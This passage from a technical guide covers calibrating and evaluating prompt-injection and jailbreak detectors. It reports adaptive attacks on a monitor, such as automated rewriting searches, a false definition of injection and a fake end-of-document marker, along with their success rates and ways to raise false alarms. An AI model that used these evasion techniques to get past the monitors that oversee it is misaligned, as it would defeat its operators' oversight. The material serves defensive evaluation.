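The score can be lowered only so far, because too much rewording ruins the attack. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) measured this on images in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. Their attack balances making the classifier output a chosen wrong label against keeping the altered images statistically similar to natural ones. At a moderate weight on similarity, 97% of the images got the wrong label, and a detector that judges 300 images at a time raised an alarm in 6% of tests. At a much higher weight, the alarms fell to 0.3%, but only 58% of the images still got the wrong label. The other 42% failed as attacks, so a detector did not need to flag them.

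Including failed attacks can move the threshold in either direction. Suppose the defender has 100 working injections and wants to catch 90% of the calibration attacks. If the defender adds 20 failed injections that score below all the working ones, the threshold must catch 108 of 120. It then has to be low enough to catch all 100 working injections and eight of the failures, so it also flags harmless sentences with similar scores. If the defender instead adds 100 crude injections that score very high but that the agent ignores, the threshold must catch 180 of 200. All 100 crude injections count towards that total, so the threshold needs to catch only 80 of the 100 that work.

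The remedy is to run each example through the whole system with the detector switched off. For the hotel filter, the defender plants the sentence in a page and checks whether the agent sends the deposit, preferably several times, because agents can behave differently from run to run. The page also matters for scoring. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) argues that scoring an injected instruction without the surrounding document does not measure the detection of indirect injection.

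Attacks taken from elsewhere need this check most. Aremu and colleagues made attacks against Mistral-7B and sent them unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B, with no monitor in place. Only 12% to 32% still produced a harmful response, depending on the attack family. In one test, *Beyond Pattern Matching* took attack prompts from a scanning tool connected to a dummy model that generates nothing, so the run gave no evidence that any of them worked. Such prompts may be acceptable for testing whether a filter recognises known patterns, but they shouldn't be used to set a threshold.

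A payment is easy to verify, but deciding whether a response to a jailbreak is really harmful takes judgement. *JailMeter* (2026) compares eight methods for deciding this, five from papers that proposed attacks and three from benchmarks. Aremu and colleagues used a language model as the judge and acknowledge that its blind spots may affect their results. A defender who uses an automatic judge should read a sample of its decisions, especially those on the lowest-scoring examples, because these examples affect the threshold most.

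### Searching for evasion and success together

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor against attacks that have to fool both the monitor and the model it protects. The monitor uses the model's attention weights to select the parts of the context that most influenced an agent's action. A second language model then checks these parts against a list of written rules to decide whether they contain an injection. Its output is yes or no, so there is no numerical threshold to recalibrate, but the attacks raise the same questions as attacks on a scored detector.

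Four of the adaptive attacks were fixed texts, written by hand, that were placed around the injection and addressed to the monitor. One gave a false definition of prompt injection. Two others, PAIR and TAP, were automatic searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the injection. After each attempt, the rewriting model received the protected model's response, the monitor's response, and the average of two scores, one for how well the attempt had worked on each. This is generous feedback, since the monitor's response includes its reasoning. The table gives attack success rates on a code-completion dataset.

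| Attack | No monitor | With AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection (static) | 32% | 3% |
| Combined injection (static) | 50% | 2% |
| PAIR | 55% | 6% |
| TAP | 60% | 8% |
| Claim that the environment is safe | 28% | 3% |
| False definition | 22% | 9% |
| Warning about false alarms | 21% | 4% |
| Fake end-of-document marker | 22% | 7% |

The monitor performed well, although most of the adaptive attacks did better against it than the static ones. The four fixed texts show why validity matters. Without a monitor, they succeeded less often than the direct injection, so the added text probably made the protected model less likely to obey. Yet the false definition had the highest success rate against AgentWatcher, at about two fifths of its rate without the monitor. For TAP, the same ratio was about an eighth. The gap between 9% and 8% is too small to mean much, but the searches could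 use the monitor's reasoning and still did no better than a text written by hand. A better search might have found evasions that they missed. Wang and colleagues say that robustness to strong adaptive attacks remains highly challenging.

Averaging the two scores can steer the search towards harmless text. If both run from 1 to 10, an injection that the monitor passes completely but the protected model ignores still gets 5.5. Measuring the final success rate corrects for this in an evaluation, but a defender who kept the highest-scoring candidates for calibration without checking them would collect failed attacks. Aremu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving a candidate a reward of 1 if the response is harmful and undetected, and 0 otherwise. However, the search may then stop just below the threshold, because a lower detector score earns no extra reward. For calibration, it is better to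 require the attack to succeed and then minimise the detector's score among the successful candidates.

### Holding out whole families

If a defender splits the finished examples at random into calibration and test halves, rewordings of the same injection will end up in both. The test then measures how well the threshold works on attacks almost identical to those used to set it.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this can inflate a result. He trained classifiers of malicious prompts on 18 datasets and tested them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation uses examples from every dataset in both training and testing, while the stricter test leaves one whole dataset out of training at a time. The area under the ROC curve was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher in ordinary cross-validation, probably because datasets have recognisable styles. Another classifier identified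 a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so a detector can score well by learning these styles rather than anything about attacks.

Recalibration fits only one number, the threshold, which leaves much less room for overfitting to the styles of particular attacks. It can still fail on a new family whose scores are lower than those in the calibration set, as in the earlier worked example. To measure this, the defender sets the threshold on all the families but one, records the detection rate on the omitted family, and repeats this for each family. The defender can then use all the families to set the final threshold. The lowest detection rate is a better guide to an unfamiliar attack than the average, because the attacker chooses the family.

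Holding out a family of attacks doesn't always reveal a weakness. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract an operator's hidden instructions. It leaves each of four attack families out of training and validation in turn, and the detector still catches at least 99.9% of every omitted family with no false positives. This is good evidence that detection transfers between those four published methods, which share a single aim, but weaker evidence about how the detector would perform against an attacker who targets it specifically.

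Attack families also overlap when their authors start from the same list of harmful requests, so the defender should separate requests as well as methods. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) goes further and tests on datasets from different sources. In one test, the benign prompts contain wording typical of attacks, which identifies detectors that react to the wording alone.

### Telling a weak attack from a robust detector

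If the search finds no working injection that scores below 0.60, the filter may be robust or the search may be weak. The scores look the same in both cases, so a defender can mistake a weak search for a robust filter and set the threshold too high.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose the binarization test, which modifies the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists and then checks whether the attack finds one. For an image classifier, they start from a clean image and usually draw 999 random alterations from inside the permitted distance and one from exactly at the limit. They keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to give the clean image and the 999 alterations one label and the remaining alteration the other. If the new layer separates them perfectly,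 the image at the limit is a valid adversarial example, and a sound attack must find it or another permitted alteration with the same label. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

When the defence includes a detector, the researchers redraw the planted image until the detector doesn't flag it. But the detector was built for a different task and may flag almost nothing in the modified one, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The researchers therefore require the attack to pass a second, inverted test as well, in which the detector flags the planted image and the attack must find an image that changes the label and is flagged.

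Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. Eleven of the evaluations failed, including those of all three defences that used detectors. One of these defences, ML-LOO, had been evaluated with an attack that targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that also targeted the detector scored 0.99, and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 99% to below 12%.

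A failed test shows that the attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but it doesn't show that the defence is broken. Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is good. In one, the researchers ran a sound attack with the wrong labels. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random alterations succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every attack with random guessing, and starting with the hardest possible test before easing it.

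This form of the test needs a permitted distance and a replaceable last layer, so it doesn't carry over directly to rewordings of text. Zimmermann and colleagues encourage developers to design their own versions. For the hotel filter, the defender could first confirm that injections phrased as booking conditions work on the agent, then modify a copy of the filter to give a very low score to any sentence phrased that way, and run the usual search on the copy without any hint about the change. If the search misses the planted weakness, then finding nothing in the real filter is no reason to leave the threshold where it is. If the search finds it, the defender still has to check whether random rewordings find it too, since a weakness that any rewording would hit is too easy a test.

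## Setting the new threshold

What a new threshold guarantees depends on how many examples the defender used to set it and on whether future inputs will resemble them.

### The procedure

In the steps below, the hotel filter's old threshold is 0.80, and its operator will accept an FPR of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. The scores are invented.

1. Split the data. The defender divides the benign sentences into a calibration set and a test set, and does the same with the attack examples, keeping all rewordings of one injection on the same side. Nothing used to fit the score may appear in either set. Some detectors need a further set. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* rescales two scores against benign images before adding them together, so its developers set aside another 5,000 images to fix the rescaling, separate from those for training, calibration and testing.

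2. Score both calibration sets with the detector exactly as it will run, including the surrounding document. For each injection, the defender records the lowest score at which it still works.

3. Compute one threshold for each limit. For the FPR, the rank rule from earlier gives the 991st of 1,000 benign scores, and any threshold at or above it meets the limit. With m attack scores and a permitted miss rate of β, the defender takes the score at rank ⌊(m+1)β⌋, counting from the smallest, and puts the threshold just below it. For 200 attacks, that is the 20th-lowest score. By the same ranking argument as for benign scores, the chance of missing a new attack from the same source is 20/201, just under 10%. Any lower threshold also meets the attack limit. The defender repeats this for each attack family and keeps the lowest result, so that a large family can't hide a small one. With fewer than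 nine examples of a family, only flagging everything guarantees a miss rate of 10%.

4. Compare the two thresholds. If the 991st benign score is 0.52 and the 20th-lowest attack score is 0.60, any threshold from 0.52 to just under 0.60 meets both limits. The upper end deletes fewer harmless sentences, and the lower end leaves more room for attacks that score below the calibration examples. Attackers adapt and hotel owners have no reason to, which favours the lower end. If the 991st benign score is 0.66, no threshold meets both limits.

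5. Freeze the threshold, record it with the detector version and the date, and only then run the test sets. A defender who dislikes the result and adjusts the threshold has turned the test sets into calibration sets, and needs new ones.

### When no threshold meets both limits

The operator can relax either limit, or treat sentences that score between 0.60 and 0.66 differently, for example by leaving them on the page but asking the user to confirm any payment. Users would then face interruptions instead of lost sentences, and the operator has to count these interruptions too.

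An estimate of how common attacks are can also settle the choice. *A Few Large Shifts* works this out for an image classifier combined with its detector. A benign image counts as a success if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector doesn't flag it. An attacked image counts as a success if the detector flags it or the classifier labels it correctly anyway. If C and R are the success rates on benign and attacked images, and a share p of all inputs are attacks, the overall accuracy is

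accuracy = (1 − p)C + pR

The table gives the results for FGSM, a simple one-step attack that ignores the detector.

| FPR | C (benign images) | R (attacked images) | C × R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 65.6% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 81.0% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 82.3% |
| 15% | 80.3% | 98.6% | 79.3% |

When p is unknown, the paper uses the FPR with the highest product C × R, which is 10%. This product is a valid but loose lower bound on accuracy. Accuracy is linear in p, so its lowest value for any p is the smaller of C and R. By that measure 5% is better, because accuracy then never falls below 88.5%. If attacks make up at most 1% of inputs, both methods give an FPR of 1%.

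Both methods also depend on R, which is misleadingly high when measured with FGSM. Against another attack, which lowers the detector's score while it misleads the classifier, R was only 21% to 23% at an FPR of 5%, and 50% to 59% at an FPR of 30%. These figures cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly beforehand, so the comparison with FGSM is rough. With these values, the same calculation would give an FPR between 30% and 50%, which few operators could accept. Changing the classifier helped far more than moving the threshold. With a classifier trained on adversarial examples, R rose to 93% at an FPR of 5%, although a separate test with three such classifiers gave 75% to 83%.

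### A safety threshold and a security threshold

The certification system of Hashmi and colleagues tests whether a known image generator could have produced a picture. It runs the generator backwards to find an input that would produce the picture, runs it forwards on that input, and compares the copy with the original in pixels, structure, appearance and meaning. Copies of generated pictures tend to be more faithful than copies of photographs. A faithful copy gets a low score, and if the score falls below the threshold for any generator, the system gives no verdict.

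Their "false positive rate" is a miss rate, and their "true positive rate", the share of authentic images that the system certifies, is one minus the FPR in the usual sense. Their limit of 1% therefore corresponds to β in the procedure above, and they set no limit on the share of authentic images that the system fails to certify.

The two thresholds for SD3 Medium mentioned earlier, 0.0365 and 0.038, are meant for different users. The lower one, the safety threshold, is for people who aren't trying to fool the system. It is the 99th percentile of the scores of unaltered generated images. To get the higher one, the security threshold, the researchers searched for the changes to the same images that raise the score most, altering each pixel by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and took the 99th percentile again. Leaving an image unchanged is a permitted attack, so the defender can keep the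 original score whenever the search ends on a lower one, and the security threshold then can't be below the safety threshold. A platform can't tell which users are attackers, so it has to apply the security threshold to everybody to get the protection.

The paper doesn't report what share of authentic images the system certifies at either threshold, or how many fewer it certifies at the stricter one. The scores of authentic and generated images overlap by 0.34, so their total variation distance is 0.66. Under the total variation bound given earlier, a system that wrongly certifies 1% of generated images can certify at most 67% of authentic ones, though the real share may be much lower.

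A test on 3,000 images from Reddit gives a rough idea of the loss. Hashmi and colleagues scored the images with SD3 Medium, and 61 passed its safety threshold of 0.0365. When they applied another generator's safety threshold of 0.038 to the same scores, 55 passed. Raising the threshold from 0.0365 to 0.038 would therefore eliminate six certificates, which is 0.2% of all the images but about 10% of the certificates issued. This estimate is uncertain because nobody checked that the images were authentic, and one of the search categories was AI art. The published thresholds also seem to be rounded, because a third generator's threshold is printed as 0.0365 too, yet 64 images passed it.

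### Testing the security threshold

The 1% limit applies to each image, not to each attacker, even for the attack that Hashmi and colleagues used in calibration. The security threshold is set so that about one in 100 attacked images from the calibration source passes. An attacker who makes 100 independent images of that kind and attacks them all therefore has a 63% chance of getting at least one certificate.

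The paper tests an attacker who makes 100 images, but all of them came from one prompt, describing a hungry man outside a pizza shop. The best of them scored 0.0148, and the attack raised that to 0.0154, far below both thresholds. Images from this prompt are evidently easy for the generator to reproduce. An attacker who can choose the scene could try crowded scenes with overlapping objects, which the researchers found generally harder to reproduce.

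A defender could allow for such attackers by making each calibration example the best of 100 attacked images. A limit of 1% then requires at least 99 simulated attackers, or 9,900 images. At the reported 11.67 seconds per image, scoring them once for a single generator takes about 32 hours, not including the time needed to run the attacks.

The score may have risen only from 0.0148 to 0.0154 because it is hard to raise, or because the search is bad at raising it. The search can't follow the real pipeline, so it uses a simplified version. A change that raises the score there may do little in the real one. The appendix also gives a formula that compares the reconstruction with the unaltered image, but a platform would have only the altered one. This may be a notation error, but if the researchers computed the score this way, they measured something slightly different from what the deployed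 system would measure.

Ordinary image damage moved the score much further. Most of the edits that Hashmi and colleagues tried left generated images near 0.015 or below, but heavy JPEG compression took them to 0.0272, and strong random noise took them to 0.0366, just over the safety threshold. The noise had a standard deviation of 25, on the same scale as the attacker's limit of 8 per pixel. It visibly spoils the picture, so it isn't an attack the system was meant to stop, but it suggests another test for weak attacks, in addition to those described earlier. A search allowed to change pixels as much as the noise does should raise the score at least as far. If it can't, the search is weak, and the security threshold of 0.038 is probably too low.

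### Sampling error

A threshold at an extreme percentile depends on very few examples. Hashmi and colleagues describe a calibration set with 200 images from SD3, so its 99th percentile depends on the two or three highest scores. Under the rank rule, the share of new SD3 images that the system wrongly certifies would average 1% over many such calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and would exceed 2% for about one set in 11. The researchers say they report each threshold with a confidence bound, but the paper doesn't contain one.

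To calculate the size of this error, suppose there are no ties. The n calibration scores then divide the benign distribution into n + 1 pieces, each holding the same share of future inputs on average. The true FPR is the total share of the j pieces above the threshold, and it follows a beta distribution with parameters j and n + 1 − j. For 100 benign examples and a nominal limit of 5%, the threshold is the 96th score. Five pieces lie above it, so the true FPR follows Beta(5, 96), with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 2.1 points. It exceeds 8% for about 9% of calibration sets. With 1,000 examples and a limit of 1%, the distribution is Beta(10, 991). Its standard deviation is 0.3 points, almost a third of the limit, and the true FPR exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of calibration sets.

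*A Few Large Shifts* measured the same effect by drawing calibration sets of different sizes and checking each threshold on separate images. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the measured FPR at a nominal FPR of 5%. The last column is for a related score, tested on 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. That score couldn't be used in deployment because it compares each image with its clean original.

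| Benign examples | Predicted by the beta distribution | Full detector | Related score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0% ± 2.1 | 5.25% ± 2.00 | 6.13% ± 2.63 |
| 250 | 4.8% ± 1.3 | 5.04% ± 1.17 | 5.50% ± 1.61 |
| 500 | 5.0% ± 1.0 | 5.50% ± 0.89 | 5.03% ± 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.0% ± 0.7 | 5.31% ± 0.59 | 4.92% ± 0.87 |
| 2,500 | 5.0% ± 0.4 | 5.51% ± 0.25 | 4.96% ± 0.68 |

The full detector behaves much as predicted. Its spread is a little too small because the researchers drew every calibration set from the same 5,000 images, so the larger sets overlap heavily. The related score does worse than predicted. With 100 examples, its average FPR is more than a point too high, which is unlikely to be chance over so many repetitions. The researchers probably caused this by rescaling the score on the same 100 examples that set the threshold, contrary to the first step of the procedure.

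A developer who wants confidence in one particular threshold, not just a correct average over many, can choose a higher rank. With 1,000 benign examples, taking the 996th score instead of the 991st gives at least 95% confidence that the true FPR is no more than 1%. The expected FPR is then only 0.5%, so the filter misses attacks that it could catch at an FPR of 1%. With 10,000 examples, the expected FPR at the same confidence rises to about 0.84%, which closes most of the gap. This guarantee requires at least 299 calibration examples, compared with 99 for the average. Bates and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to all thresholds at once.

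### Too narrow a range of benign inputs

More examples don't help if they are all of one kind. *A Few Large Shifts* calibrated the related score on 5,000 images with a single harmless alteration, then measured the FPR on other alterations. The nominal rate was 5% throughout.

| Calibration images | FPR, cropped | FPR, mirrored | FPR, noisy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped only | 5.0% | 26.6% | 22.3% | 96.1% |
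| Mirrored only | 23.7% | 5.0% | 23.3% | 97.8% |
| Noisy only | 65.6% | 54.3% | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| All three | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 88.4% |

Each narrow calibration set met its target on its own kind of image and failed on the others. The detection rates of 96% and 98% were higher than the mixed set's 88%, but they came with false alarms on about a quarter of the images left out of calibration. In the third row, the rescaling must have changed as well as the threshold, because with a fixed score, a threshold that flags more benign images of every kind can't catch fewer attacks.

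The full detector, with its score fixed, had the same problem. A threshold set on clean photographs for an FPR of 5% flagged 35% of photographs with added noise and 79% of pixelated ones, although changes in brightness and contrast made almost no difference. The relative error can be larger at stricter limits. In another test with strong noise, the FPR rose from a nominal 5% to 17.5%, and from a nominal 1% to 12.4%. Recalibrating on the new kind of image restores the intended rate, but adding attack examples does not. Similarly, a hotel filter calibrated only on room descriptions might delete cancellation terms, which contain instructions in much the same tone as an injection.

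### What a conformal guarantee requires

The rank rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use scores to guarantee error rates, whatever the shape of the score distribution. These methods assume that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of seeing them. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable.

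The procedure assumes exchangeability twice. The limit on the FPR requires future benign inputs to be exchangeable with the benign calibration set, so an attacker who only rewrites injections does not affect that limit. The limit on the miss rate requires future attacks to be exchangeable with the attack examples, which is no longer true once an attacker reacts to the new threshold.

An attacker can also try to raise false alarms on benign inputs until operators switch the detector off. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an analogous attack on classifiers that output a set of possible labels. The attack alters an image to make the set as large as possible. A set containing every label always includes the correct one, but it is useless because it rules nothing out.

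Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, study that kind of attack on systems that judge a whole batch of inputs together. These systems limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged inputs that are really benign. The attacker alters a few benign inputs in the batch so that the system flags them. Of m inputs, m₀ are benign, the attacker alters a of the benign ones, and the system then flags R inputs. If the target rate is α, the theorem gives

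FDR after the attack ≤ α(m₀ − a)/m + a × E[1/max(R, 1)]

where E is the average over random draws of the data. The first term covers the benign inputs that the attacker left alone. They are still exchangeable with the calibration data, so the original limit still applies to them. The second term assumes the worst about the others, that every altered input becomes a false alarm. In a batch of 1,000 with 900 benign inputs and a target of 10%, altering 50 inputs raises the bound to about 42% if the system flags 150.

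Altering very few inputs can void the guarantee. In a simulation with normally distributed data and batches of 1,000, Zhang and colleagues found that the bound stays within the target with at most one altered input when 100 inputs are truly unusual, and at most nine when 300 are. They also tested an attacker who sees only which inputs the system flagged. The attacker trains a substitute model on those labels, picks the unflagged inputs closest to being flagged and alters them until the substitute flags them. The FDR rose significantly while the detection rate stayed high, so a defender who watched only the detection rate wouldn't notice the attack. These systems use a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to set their cutoff from all the scores in the batch. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) shows that this step is not always robust to attack.

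### Guarantees that allow for attacks

Li (2026) proves in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* that calibrating on attacked examples can restore a coverage guarantee. The system uses a language model to label network connections, and returns a set of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. An attacker can change some features of a connection, such as its duration and the number of packets sent, so Li applies random changes of that kind to the calibration data before computing the threshold. The guarantee holds if the attacker's changes come from the same random process, because the altered calibration data and the altered new input are then exchangeable again.

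The proof requires the attacker to draw changes at random, without regard to the score or the threshold. Li's list of attacks outside the guarantee includes those that use gradients, substitute models or queries to the detector. The same argument can cover the search that Hashmi and colleagues use, even though that search follows the score. It does so as long as everyone runs the same search on each image separately and nobody adjusts it after seeing the threshold, but a real attacker has no reason to meet these conditions.

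Li also shows that if the attacker departs from the expected process, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration scores and the scores under the real attack. In his tests, an attack built on a substitute model left coverage near its target, but one that queried the deployed model's score at every step lowered coverage by up to 19 percentage points. For an injection filter, the miss rate can likewise exceed its limit by at most that distance. The defender can't know the distance in advance because it depends on future attacks.

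Adversarially robust conformal prediction is meant to remove that dependence. According to Li, most methods in the field use a proven limit on how far an attacker can move the score, often obtained by averaging the score over many randomly altered copies of the input. If no permitted change can lower an attack's score by more than M, the defender computes the threshold from unaltered attacks and lowers it by M. The limit on misses then holds against every permitted attack, including undiscovered ones.

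Lowering the threshold to guard against adversarial shifts can greatly increase the false positive rate (FPR). The example detector from earlier, with benign scores at N(0,1) and attacks at N(4,1), catches 90% of attacks at a threshold of 2.72, with an FPR of 0.33%. Guarding against a shift of M = 1 lowers the threshold to 1.72 and raises the FPR to 4.3%. For M = 2, the FPR is 24%. Benign users face these higher rates even if no attacker can achieve the full shift, and proofs often allow for larger shifts than real attacks produce. Li adds that limits on the shift are hard to prove for a language model that can be used only through its outputs.

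Li's own solution is to compute the score only from features that the attacker can't change. The attack then has no effect on the score, and the coverage guarantee holds exactly. The system must also drop any feature computed from a controllable one, such as average packet size, which changes with the packet count. Li finds these dependent features by changing the controllable ones and checking which others change. In 180 attack attempts on three language models, the remaining features never changed. When he removed only the directly controllable features, coverage still fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points under attack.

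Discarding the features lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points. That may be acceptable for network connections, where the other end of the connection determines many of the measurements. But an attacker targeting the hotel filter writes the whole sentence, so a score based only on what the attacker can't change could use little besides where the page came from.

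## Measuring the cost on ordinary inputs

Once the defender has frozen a new threshold, the next step is to measure its effect on ordinary users. "Clean accuracy" can refer to at least five different quantities, and some of them can improve while those users get worse service.

| Quantity | Measured on | Effect of a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the FPR | All benign inputs | Falls or stays the same |
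| Detector's accuracy on a balanced test set | Equal numbers of benign inputs and attacks | Can rise or fall |
| Protected model's accuracy on accepted inputs | Benign inputs that the detector lets through | Can rise or fall |
| Share accepted and handled correctly | All benign inputs | Falls or stays the same |
| Share of user tasks completed | Whole tasks, with no attacker present | Usually falls, by an amount that the FPR doesn't determine |

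Accuracy on a balanced test set is the average of the detection rate and one minus the FPR. For the earlier detector, with attack scores distributed as N(1.5,1), lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 0.75 raises balanced accuracy from 60% to 77%, although the FPR rises from 1% to 23%. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the same change lowers the share of real traffic that the detector classifies correctly from 99% to 77%.

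The protected model's accuracy on accepted inputs can mislead in a different way. As a hypothetical example, suppose a language model without a detector answers 920 of 1,000 benign questions correctly.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Questions flagged | 10 | 60 |
| Questions accepted | 990 | 940 |
| Accepted and answered correctly | 916 | 890 |
| Accuracy on accepted questions | 92.5% | 94.7% |
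| Share of all questions accepted and answered correctly | 91.6% | 89.0% |

The model would have answered only 26 of the 50 newly flagged questions correctly, so removing them raises its accuracy on the questions still accepted. This happens whenever the model does worse on the newly flagged inputs than on those still accepted, which is likely if unusual inputs cause errors in both the model and the detector. But 26 questions that used to get a correct answer now get none. A reader can calculate the share of all questions that are accepted and answered correctly by multiplying the accuracy on accepted questions by one minus the FPR.

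The effect on whole tasks is harder to measure, because one task may involve many inputs and an agent may find a way around a missing one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) estimates this effect without running an agent. It replays the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in two benchmarks, with no attacker present, and passes every tool output to the detector. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. This method takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to judge which outputs are benign, but measuring how many tasks an agent actually completes requires running a real one.

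### What a small test can miss

In the earlier example with slack, tightening the threshold raised the FPR to 0.33%. A test on 500 benign inputs would show at most one false alarm about half the time, and none at all 19% of the time. A developer who sees none can't conclude that the FPR is zero. The highest FPR still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

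which is about 0.6%. For n inputs without a false alarm, the bound is roughly 3/n. At a million benign inputs a day, an FPR of 0.33% produces 3,300 false alarms, and one of 0.6% produces 6,000.

For example, in Liu's results, the publicly released injection detector Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 benign outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. It flagged 0.7% of 1,533 benign outputs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. These results don't conflict, because a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.7% would flag none of 339 independent benign outputs about 9% of the time. The AgentDojo outputs also aren't independent, since they came from only 97 tasks. Zero blocked tasks out of 97 is compatible with a detector that blocks up to 3% of benign tasks.

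The bootstrap, which computes intervals by resampling the test data, doesn't help when the test had no false alarms. Every resample also has none, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. An exact binomial bound, like the one above, avoids this problem.

### Repeated checks

When a monitor checks an agent at every step, false alarms add up over a session as they do over the sentences of a page. If each check has an FPR of f and the checks are independent, the share of benign sessions with at least one false alarm after k checks is

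1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If each of 32 independent checks flags a fraction f = 1% of ordinary sessions, 27.5% of those sessions will trigger at least one check. If the same sessions trigger every check, the share is 1%. It cannot exceed 32%, however the checks are related.

Liu's measurements show how much this matters. The AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 tool outputs each.

| Detector | FPR per tool output | Share of tasks blocked |
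|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |

For ProtectAI v1, the formula predicts about 12%, close to the measured rate. Prompt Guard 1 flags slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but blocks far fewer tasks, so its false alarms must be concentrated in fewer tasks. The FPR per check therefore can't replace a measurement on whole tasks. Recalibration can also do little about some of these false alarms, such as PIGuard's score of 1.00 for a message confirming that a password had been updated.

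A defender can set the threshold for the whole session instead. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) monitors image generators as they remove noise step by step, and proves that two methods keep the false alarm rate of the whole sequence within a limit α. The first records the highest score in each benign calibration sequence and applies the usual rank rule to those maxima. The second, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of checks. Both require new benign sequences to be exchangeable with the calibration sequences.

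For a limit of 1% over 32 checks, the Bonferroni correction allows each check about 0.03%. The rank rule then needs at least 3,199 benign sequences to give a finite threshold, while the method based on maxima needs only 99. The method based on maxima also accounts for any dependence between the checks, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. However, it requires a fixed number of checks, and some agents run indefinitely. For continuous monitoring, *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm within a moving window and sets the threshold by simulation. Successive scores in that setting are strongly correlated because they come from overlapping stretches of data. In the paper's simulations, standard approaches were either too strict or failed to control false alarms.

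### Calibrating over 32 steps

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the maxima to calibrate a jailbreak monitor. TERM is a defence that alters a language model's internal computation while the model writes. Its control signal compares how widely the model's attention is spread during writing with how widely it was spread while reading the prompt, and accumulates the differences over successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The defence adjusts its strength continuously and has no alarm threshold, but the researchers also tested the signal as a detector, without changing the model's output.

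The monitor checked each response up to 32 times, starting before the first token. The benign prompts were the 550 in XSTest and OKTest, two collections of harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to eliminate jobs at a company. Dang and colleagues divided the prompts into five parts, keeping duplicates together. They set the threshold on four parts so that at most 5% of the benign responses triggered an alarm at any check, then tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

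On the held-out prompts, 72 of 1,650 benign responses (4.36%) across three language models raised a false alarm. If the checks were independent, a 5% false-alarm limit on each one would have allowed false alarms in about 81% of responses.

The choice of unit also affects which detector looks better. A simpler detector, based only on the spread of attention, raised false alarms in 5.09% of responses, more than the TERM signal did. But its alarms were shorter, so it was in an alarm state for 0.57% of the steps in benign responses, compared with 1.23% for the TERM signal. The share of responses matters if an alarm stops the response, but the share of steps may matter more if an alarm only slows the model down while it lasts.

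The 4.36% result is for a variant of the signal whose direction the researchers had adjusted for detection. The original signal caught almost no attacks when they treated higher values as more suspicious. The calibration and test prompts came from the same two collections, so the result doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary conversations. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

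### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured what happens when the benign inputs change after calibration. They tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces, meaning the changes it would cause to the model's weights in training, with those of reference prompts.
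- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

They also tested windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable each stretch of the text is. They ran all five methods on the chat models Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign messages from each of two collections of real conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat messages, depending on the model, and GradSafe flagged 30.4% of them on Mistral. The FPR exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model on each of these two collections.

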